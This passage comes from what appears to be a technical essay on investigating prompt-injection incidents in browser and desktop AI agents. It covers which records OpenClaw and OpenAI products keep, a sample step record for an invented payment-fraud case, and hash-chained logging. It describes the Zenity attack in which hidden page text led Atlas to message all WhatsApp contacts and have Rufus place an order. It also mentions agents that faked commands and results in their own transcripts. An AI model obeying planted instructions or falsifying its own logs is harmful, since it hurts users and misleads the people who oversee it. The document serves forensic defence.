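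Computed scores are harder to influence with a simple request. TracLLM measures how much a passage raises the probability of an existing output and never asks the model for its opinion, so a passage's request not to be cited should not affect the score. The experiment doesn't confirm this, because the TracLLM results in that comparison came from the unaltered passages. AttnTrace reports that its method withstood an attack designed specifically to evade it.

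An investigator who uses a model as a reader should give it no tools or network access, so that planted text can't make it act. It also helps to number the passages and accept only a number as the answer. Liu and colleagues similarly restrict the model that settles disagreements. Accepting only a number keeps an attacker's words out of the written finding, but the attacker may still change which number the model picks.

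To check whether text addressed to AI systems is steering the model's reading, the investigator can repeat the reading on a copy with that text removed. If the model names the portal notice in nine of ten readings of the edited copy but only two of ten readings of the original, the deleted text was probably steering it. The edited copy is only for this comparison, because the deleted text may also have steered the agent. Whichever passage the model names, the investigator still has to confirm its influence with a removal test on the original input.

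## What products keep today, and what the record of a step should contain

A removal test needs the exact input the model received, but an investigator can't assume that anyone kept it. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, studied the data left behind by OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant that people run on their own computers and that can control a browser, send email and run commands. OpenClaw keeps a detailed history of each session, but not the input it assembles for the model.

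### What OpenClaw leaves on disk

Gruber and Hilgert installed OpenClaw on a virtual Linux machine. They copied the disk before and after each action, then compared the copies to see which files had changed.

The most useful file was the session transcript. Each entry has its own number and the number of the entry it follows. When the agent uses a tool, one entry contains the tool's name and settings, and a later entry with the same call number contains the result. If a browser tool returned the text of the printer's portal, that text should be in the result entry.

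OpenClaw combines this history with a system prompt, memory files and tool descriptions, but doesn't save the combined text. A report in the session index lists which files OpenClaw added and how many characters each contributed, but it can be missing or out of date. The transcript marks where OpenClaw summarised older material, so an investigator can tell when the model stopped receiving the full history.

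The memory files may also have changed since the incident. The transcript includes the agent's own reads and edits, so an investigator can rebuild some earlier versions, but it doesn't record any edits the bookkeeper made in a text editor.

Separate runtime logs list the tools available to the model and the start and end of each tool call. OpenClaw deletes log files older than 24 hours whenever logging starts or its settings change. Someone who restarts OpenClaw two days after an incident to see whether the problem recurs could therefore destroy evidence. Deleted sessions are easier to recover, because OpenClaw only renames the transcript and removes it from the index.

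Repeating the session doesn't reliably recover what the records are missing. When Gruber and Hilgert asked for a reminder, the agent could create a scheduled task or edit a file of things to check periodically, depending on what else was in its input. Settings files and folder layouts stayed the same between runs, while reasoning, tool choices and the agent's notes varied. Finding different files after a second run therefore isn't evidence that someone tampered with those from the first.

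The study covers one operating system and a version of OpenClaw from early February 2026, and it excludes computer memory and network traffic. OpenClaw has changed quickly since then. Its transcripts are still fairly detailed compared with the records from AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for groups of cooperating agents. An earlier study that Gruber and Hilgert discuss recovered no structured record of AutoGen's tool calls, and AutoGen had already dropped its runtime logging.

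### What commercial products keep

A commercial assistant leaves some evidence on the user's computer and some with the vendor. *Digital Forensic Investigation of the ChatGPT Windows Application* (Wanniarachchi Kankanamge, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) examines a computer's disk, memory and network traffic, and reports that chat history and other traces can be recovered even after deletion. The network captures revealed addresses, ports and protocols, but only when the capture was running before the user typed anything. Such a capture could show that the bookkeeper's computer contacted OpenAI at 09:14, but not what a web page contained. The study covers the chat application, which may not store the same things as a browser agent.

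An agent that browses on a remote machine leaves less on the user's computer. ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's product for longer tasks, runs a browser in the cloud. According to OpenAI's help page *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, this browser has its own cookies and signed-in sessions, so the history in the bookkeeper's ordinary browser wouldn't include the agent's visit to the portal. How website information is handled depends on the user's data settings, according to the same page, but it doesn't specify whether OpenAI keeps page captures or model inputs. ChatGPT's desktop app also has a built-in browser with its own browser state, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. An investigator therefore has to find out which browser the agent used before deciding where to look.

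OpenAI was more specific about its retired ChatGPT agent. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, screenshots and browsing history stayed in the conversation until the user deleted it, and OpenAI then removed them within 90 days. The agent took no screenshots while the user controlled the browser, which protected passwords but also left no image of anything else displayed during that time. For business customers, the compliance logs included conversations but not the agent's individual actions or its chain of thought.

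ChatGPT Work has a similar gap. *Securing ChatGPT Work* (2026), a guide by the security vendor Harmonic Security that cites OpenAI's administrator documentation, lists prompts and responses as contents of the compliance logs, but not files, actions or tool calls. OpenAI describes the log events as immutable and append-only, but this doesn't help recover a page that was never logged. OpenAI keeps the events for 30 days, so customers who need them for longer have to download them continuously.

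Thirty days can be too short for payment fraud. If the bookkeeper's agent paid on 18 March and the printer first asked about its missing money on 20 April, the log entries would have expired three days earlier.

Harmonic Security recommends collecting logs from every system the agent used and matching them to prompts by time. In the payment case, the bank's log would show the transfer to account 9032. This would be good evidence of what the agent did, but the bank cannot know which web page supplied the number.

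OpenAI's Atlas browser offered businesses even less. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas for Enterprise*, it produced no compliance logs and did not connect to the tools that companies use for security monitoring and legal discovery. Atlas could store memories of a user's browsing, which OpenAI describes as facts and insights "but not full page content".

Products can also send a model more than a screenshot shows. In September 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* announced Appshots for Windows, a shortcut for sharing an application window with ChatGPT. It attaches a screenshot and text from the application that "can extend beyond the visible area". Appshots involves a user sharing a window rather than an agent browsing, but an archive that kept only the screenshot would be incomplete in the same way.

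In June, Microsoft (2026) announced a guide to investigating Microsoft 365 Copilot and Azure AI services. Its approach starts with metadata from the company's telemetry, which identifies who used the assistant, when, and which resources were involved. An investigator could use it to find out that Copilot had opened a supplier's document, then look for the document itself. The guide covers workplace assistants, so it doesn't establish what Copilot keeps when it reads a page in Edge.

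| Record | Page content | Full model input | Actions | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw transcript | Whatever its tools returned | No | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT agent, user's history | Screenshots | Not stated | Browsing history | Yes |
| ChatGPT agent, compliance logs | Not stated | Not stated | No | Yes |
| ChatGPT Work, compliance logs | Not stated | Not stated | No | Prompts and responses |
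| Microsoft 365 Copilot telemetry | Not stated | Not stated | User, time and resources | Not stated |

Where an entry is "Not stated", the vendor may still hold internal logs that customers can't retrieve, so an early request to preserve them is worthwhile.

Investigators are starting to get better guides to what products keep. Forensic Focus' *Digital Forensics Round-Up, August 26 2026* (2026) reports that Frontier Forensics has published a guide to ChatGPT workspaces and OpenAI's developer platform. It covers where the evidence is, which logging a customer must switch on before an incident, and how soon the data expires. Guides to Claude, Gemini and Copilot are due to follow. For assistants that store data locally, IRFlow Timeline's *AI Query History and AI App Artifacts* describes a tool that gathers prompts, responses and tool calls into one timeline. These resources save time, but no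 tool can recover a model input the product never stored.

### The WhatsApp messages sent by Atlas

At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, the security company Zenity presented a case that would be hard to reconstruct from a conversation log. Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam* reports that Zenity's researchers asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter through a link on X. The linked page contained hidden instructions for the agent. Atlas opened WhatsApp Web, where the user was already logged in, and invited every contact to sign up too. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* adds that a planted comment on X directed Atlas to the page.

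Suppose an investigator starts with a complaint from one of the contacts. The conversation with Atlas contains an ordinary request to join a newsletter. The browsing history, if it still exists, lists X, then the planted page, then WhatsApp Web. WhatsApp has the text and times of the messages.

That sequence suggests that the page prompted the messages, but it also fits other explanations. The instruction to message people might have been in the comment on X. The agent might also have promoted the newsletter without any instruction because it misjudged how much the user wanted to help the newsletter. The messages were about the newsletter the user had asked for, so they could easily look like an attempt at the task that went too far.

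To identify the page as the source, the investigator would need its saved DOM and styles, which would contain the instructions and show that a person couldn't see them. The stored model input from the step before Atlas opened WhatsApp would show whether the model received them. The action record would have to show that Atlas chose to open WhatsApp next. The investigator could then remove the hidden text from the stored input, run the step again and see whether Atlas still went to WhatsApp.

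The text of the X thread also matters because it may show why Atlas visited the page. According to SecurityWeek, the comment led Atlas to the page, which then led it to message the contacts. If the archive began when Atlas left X, the investigator would find the page but miss the comment.

Gulf News reports that in a separate demonstration on Amazon, Atlas added a tablet to the cart and Amazon's own assistant, Rufus, placed the order at Atlas's request. Atlas's record would therefore contain no click on a purchase button. An investigator would need the records of both assistants and the message that passed between them.

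Zenity's researchers wrote the planted content, so they knew the cause before Atlas sent anything. They showed that a page could make Atlas send the messages. Neither news report describes anyone doing the harder task of tracing the messages back to the page from stored records. A fair test would give the records to someone who didn't know where the instruction was, and would include sessions in which no page contained an instruction.

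*Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, describes a proof-of-concept attack, but its AI-generated summary refers to "significant harm to users' privacy and property", which could mislead someone counting real victims.

Zenity told OpenAI about the problem in January 2026. OpenAI says it strengthened Atlas's protections earlier this year, but in August SecurityWeek described the findings as still unpatched. OpenAI had already announced that it would discontinue Atlas on 9 August, so the case is now mainly useful as an example of what an agent needs to record.

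### One filled-in record

A harness could save the following record for step 2 of the payment case, when the agent reads the portal and writes down the false account number. The values are invented. Each file code is the start of a hash that identifies the stored file.

```
SESSION 0318-A       STEP 2        FOLLOWS STEP 1
Harness              version 2.14.0
Model                example-model-2026-02-10
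Settings             temperature 1.0; output limit 4,000 tokens

PAGE
Address              https://portal.printer.example/account
Response received    09:14:03.120              file 7c1e
Capture began        09:14:05.200
  Screenshot         2,560 x 1,600 PNG         file e66b
  DOM and styles     with element positions    file b04a
  Accessibility tree                           file 19fd
Capture ended        09:14:05.380
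Changes in between   none detected
Window               1,280 x 800; scroll position 0
Main frame           portal.printer.example
Chat frame           helpdesk.example
                     NOT CAPTURED: access refused

MODEL INPUT
Sent                 09:14:05.910
Complete text        file 52c9
Image as sent        1,280 x 800 PNG           file a8d3
Page text            2,914 characters; none cut

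OUTPUT
Received             09:14:10.300              file 3f70
Action               write note N7:
                     "Printer's new account ends in 9032"
Target               agent's notes
Carried out          09:14:10.420

EARLIER TEXT CONTAINING "9032"
Visible notice       page text, characters 1,208-1,211
                     left 240, top 212
Hidden block         page text, characters 2,655-2,658
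                     left -9,999, top 0
Steps before this    no match

INTEGRITY
Previous record      hash 91b2
This record          hash d405
```

The complete text in file 52c9 has to include everything a re-run needs, including the page text and the full tool descriptions the model received. OpenClaw's prompt report, for example, can list the tools by name without preserving those descriptions.

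An investigator can now show that the model received 9032 in two places and had no earlier textual source for it. The positions show that one copy was on the screen and the other far outside the window. The response in file 7c1e would show whether both passages came from the printer's server.

The record doesn't identify which copy the agent used, but it contains what the investigator needs to re-run the step, and the re-run could identify the copy. The list of earlier text comes from an exact search, so it would also miss a number that appeared only in an image or was written out in words.

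The harness noted in the record that it couldn't open the chat frame. If it had left that entry blank, an investigator might assume there was no chat box. The note shows that the frame could have held a third copy of the number, which the investigator can look for in the image in file a8d3.

The harness should record the target of a click in more detail than the target of a note, saving the element the model chose, the coordinates, and the element that actually received the click. If the agent asked the user for approval first, the harness should also save the exact wording of that request. ChatGPT's cloud browser, for example, asks for confirmation before a payment. A message that gave the payee's name but not the account number would have given the bookkeeper little chance to notice the fraud.

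The record also needs a separate entry for what the user was shown. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw's transcript can contain reasoning and tool results that OpenClaw never displays. A warning in the transcript therefore doesn't prove that the user had a chance to read it.

### What a missing item leaves unanswered

Developers whose harness can't save everything should at least know what they lose by leaving each item out. Each row below assumes that one item is missing and that no other record replaces it.

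| Missing item | Question that nobody can answer |
|---|---|
| Exact model input | Did the notice reach the model, and what else did the model have? |
| Image as sent | Could the model have read the portal's small print? |
| DOM | Did the page contain text that the screenshot doesn't show? |
| Accessibility tree | What name did the browser give the button that the agent selected? |
| Styles and positions | Could a person have seen the second copy of 9032? |
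| Frame origins | Did the printer's page or an embedded site supply the text? |
| Network responses | Did the server send the notice, or did a script add it? |
| Model version and settings | Would a re-run test the same system that made the payment? |
| Action and target | Did the click reach the element that the model chose? |
| Links to earlier steps | Which page did the number in the agent's notes come from? |
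| Times | Was the notice on the page before the agent wrote the number? |

The record should first include the exact model input, because it shows whether the content reached the model and makes a removal test possible. The DOM and styles come next, because the input doesn't show which text was hidden on the page. An investigator can often rebuild the accessibility tree from a complete saved page using the same browser version, but can't recover the page's styles from the tree, which never contained them.

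The record of a step should include the model version as well as the page content. Atlas gave enterprise customers no way to keep the browser on one version, so two sessions a week apart could have run on different software.

Links between steps take little effort to save during a run but are difficult to recover later. In Shah and Kathrotia's simulated runs, removing the links between inputs and outputs halved the share of faults that their method traced correctly. When the agent writes note N7, the harness should attach the step number and the input file. When step 4 later uses the note, the record of that step should point to N7. An investigator can then trace the note back to the portal without guessing which of several similar notes the agent used.

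### Putting the records on one timeline

A harness usually can't take a screenshot, copy the DOM and build the accessibility tree at the same instant. The captures in the example took 180 milliseconds. If the notice had appeared partway through, it could be in the DOM but not in the screenshot, and an investigator might wrongly conclude that someone had hidden it.

The harness can guard against this by counting changes to the page and reading the counter at the start and end of the capture. If the two numbers match, the saved files probably describe the same page. If they differ, the harness can take the captures again or mark them as inconsistent. The counter will miss some changes, such as movement inside a canvas, so the record should still include the start and end times.

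Comparing the harness with the portal's server is harder because their clocks may disagree. A request that appears in both logs provides a way to measure the difference. Let *t*₁ be when the harness sends the request, *t*₂ when the server receives it, *t*₃ when the server replies, and *t*₄ when the harness gets the reply. The server's clock is then ahead of the harness's by about

[(*t*₂ − *t*₁) + (*t*₃ − *t*₄)] / 2.

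Suppose the harness sent its request at 09:14:03.030 and got the reply at 09:14:03.120, while the server logged receiving the request at 09:14:01.070 and sending the reply at 09:14:01.080. The formula gives −2.000 seconds, so the server's clock was two seconds behind the harness's. This estimate is off by at most half the messages' total travel time, or 0.04 seconds.

Suppose the harness saved no copy of the page, and the portal adds new notices to pages that are already open. The false notice is logged in the portal at 09:14:04.000, apparently 1.2 seconds before the capture began. After the correction, its time is 09:14:06.000, after the capture had ended. The notice therefore couldn't have been in the input that the harness sent from that capture, and the investigator would have to look elsewhere for the number.

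Matching records by a shared identifier, when one exists, is more reliable than matching them by time. In OpenClaw, a tool call has the same number in the transcript and the runtime log, so an investigator can match the entries directly. The log's lists of available tools have no link to a session. Gruber and Hilgert suggest matching them to sessions by how soon they appear after a run starts, but this could become ambiguous if several sessions start together.

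### A pop-up between two captures

A recorder can also miss evidence because of the rule that decides when it saves a page. For example, a recorder might save the page after a change and then ignore further changes for 15 seconds. It saves the portal at 09:14:00. A pop-up opens at 09:14:04, the agent clicks it at 09:14:07, and it closes at 09:14:09. The next capture, at 09:14:15, shows the page without the pop-up, so the archive has no record of what the agent clicked.

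On a page that changes constantly, this recorder would make one capture every 15 seconds. A pop-up that opens at a random moment and stays for five seconds would fall between captures with probability

1 − 5/15 = 2/3.

A cooldown saves space, which is reasonable for a general history of the session, but it shouldn't apply to the record of a step. The harness should save the page every time it prepares a model input, and check the target again just before it carries out the action. A small log of changes can cover the time in between. In the example above, the log would show the pop-up opening, the click and the pop-up closing, even if the full page copies were 15 seconds apart.

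Capturing the page on a faster timer is a weaker solution. A recorder that captured the page every second could still miss a dialogue that opened under the pointer for half a second, and it would fill most of its storage with identical copies of the page made while the model was generating its answer.

### Making changes detectable

Investigators normally hash evidence when they collect it, as Wanniarachchi Kankanamge and colleagues did using two hashing methods. The hashes can only help detect changes made after collection, so if someone edited the transcript the night before, the investigator would hash and preserve the edited version.

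The harness can cover the earlier period by linking each step's record to the one before it. If *r*ᵢ is the record of step *i*, its hash is

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *r*ᵢ),

where H is the hashing method and ‖ means that the software joins the two pieces of data. Changing 9032 to 4471 in the record of step 2 would change that step's hash. The hash stored at step 3 would no longer match, and neither would any that followed.

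A hash chain alone doesn't prevent someone who controls the whole archive from hiding changes. They could alter step 2 and recalculate every later hash, or delete the final step, step 5, and leave a shorter chain that still passes the check. The harness should send the latest hash and step number to a separate system after every step. If that system has a hash for step 5 and the archive ends at step 4, the investigator knows that a record is missing.

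The agent shouldn't be able to write to either place. By default, OpenClaw keeps its transcripts in the user's home directory, and the agent may be able to run commands on the same computer. Unless the owner has restricted those commands, a page that gains control of the agent could make it edit the evidence. Gruber and Hilgert suggest comparing the transcript with the runtime log, because a tool call that appears only in the log may indicate tampering. After about a day, this comparison may no longer be possible because OpenClaw may have deleted the log.

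An entry can have a valid hash and still be false. The agents in the Hugging Face attack faked commands and results in their own transcripts, and a hash chain would have preserved those entries. The harness therefore has to record what it observes directly, such as the page response and the element that received the click, instead of relying on the agent's description. Even then, a compromised harness could write a false record from the start. A log from the bank or the printer helps because neither company's system depends on the harness.

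Complete records also contain information an attacker would want to steal, which can include passwords, private messages and every page the agent opened while logged in. The harness can encrypt the archive and withhold the key from the agent. For an especially sensitive value, it can store a keyed hash, which is a hash calculated with a secret. The same account number then produces the same hash at every step, so an investigator can follow it without seeing the number. A plain hash wouldn't protect a ten-digit account number, because someone could hash every possible number until one matched.

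If the harness replaces an account number in the only copy of the model input, the investigator can no longer re-run the original step. It is better to keep a redacted copy for routine review and an encrypted original for serious incidents, with a separate log of who opens the original.

Storage is probably a smaller obstacle. If each step needs 8 megabytes, a 40-step session takes 320 megabytes before the harness removes duplicates. Hashes also let the harness identify duplicates, so it needs to store only one copy of a system prompt, font or stylesheet that appears in all 40 steps.
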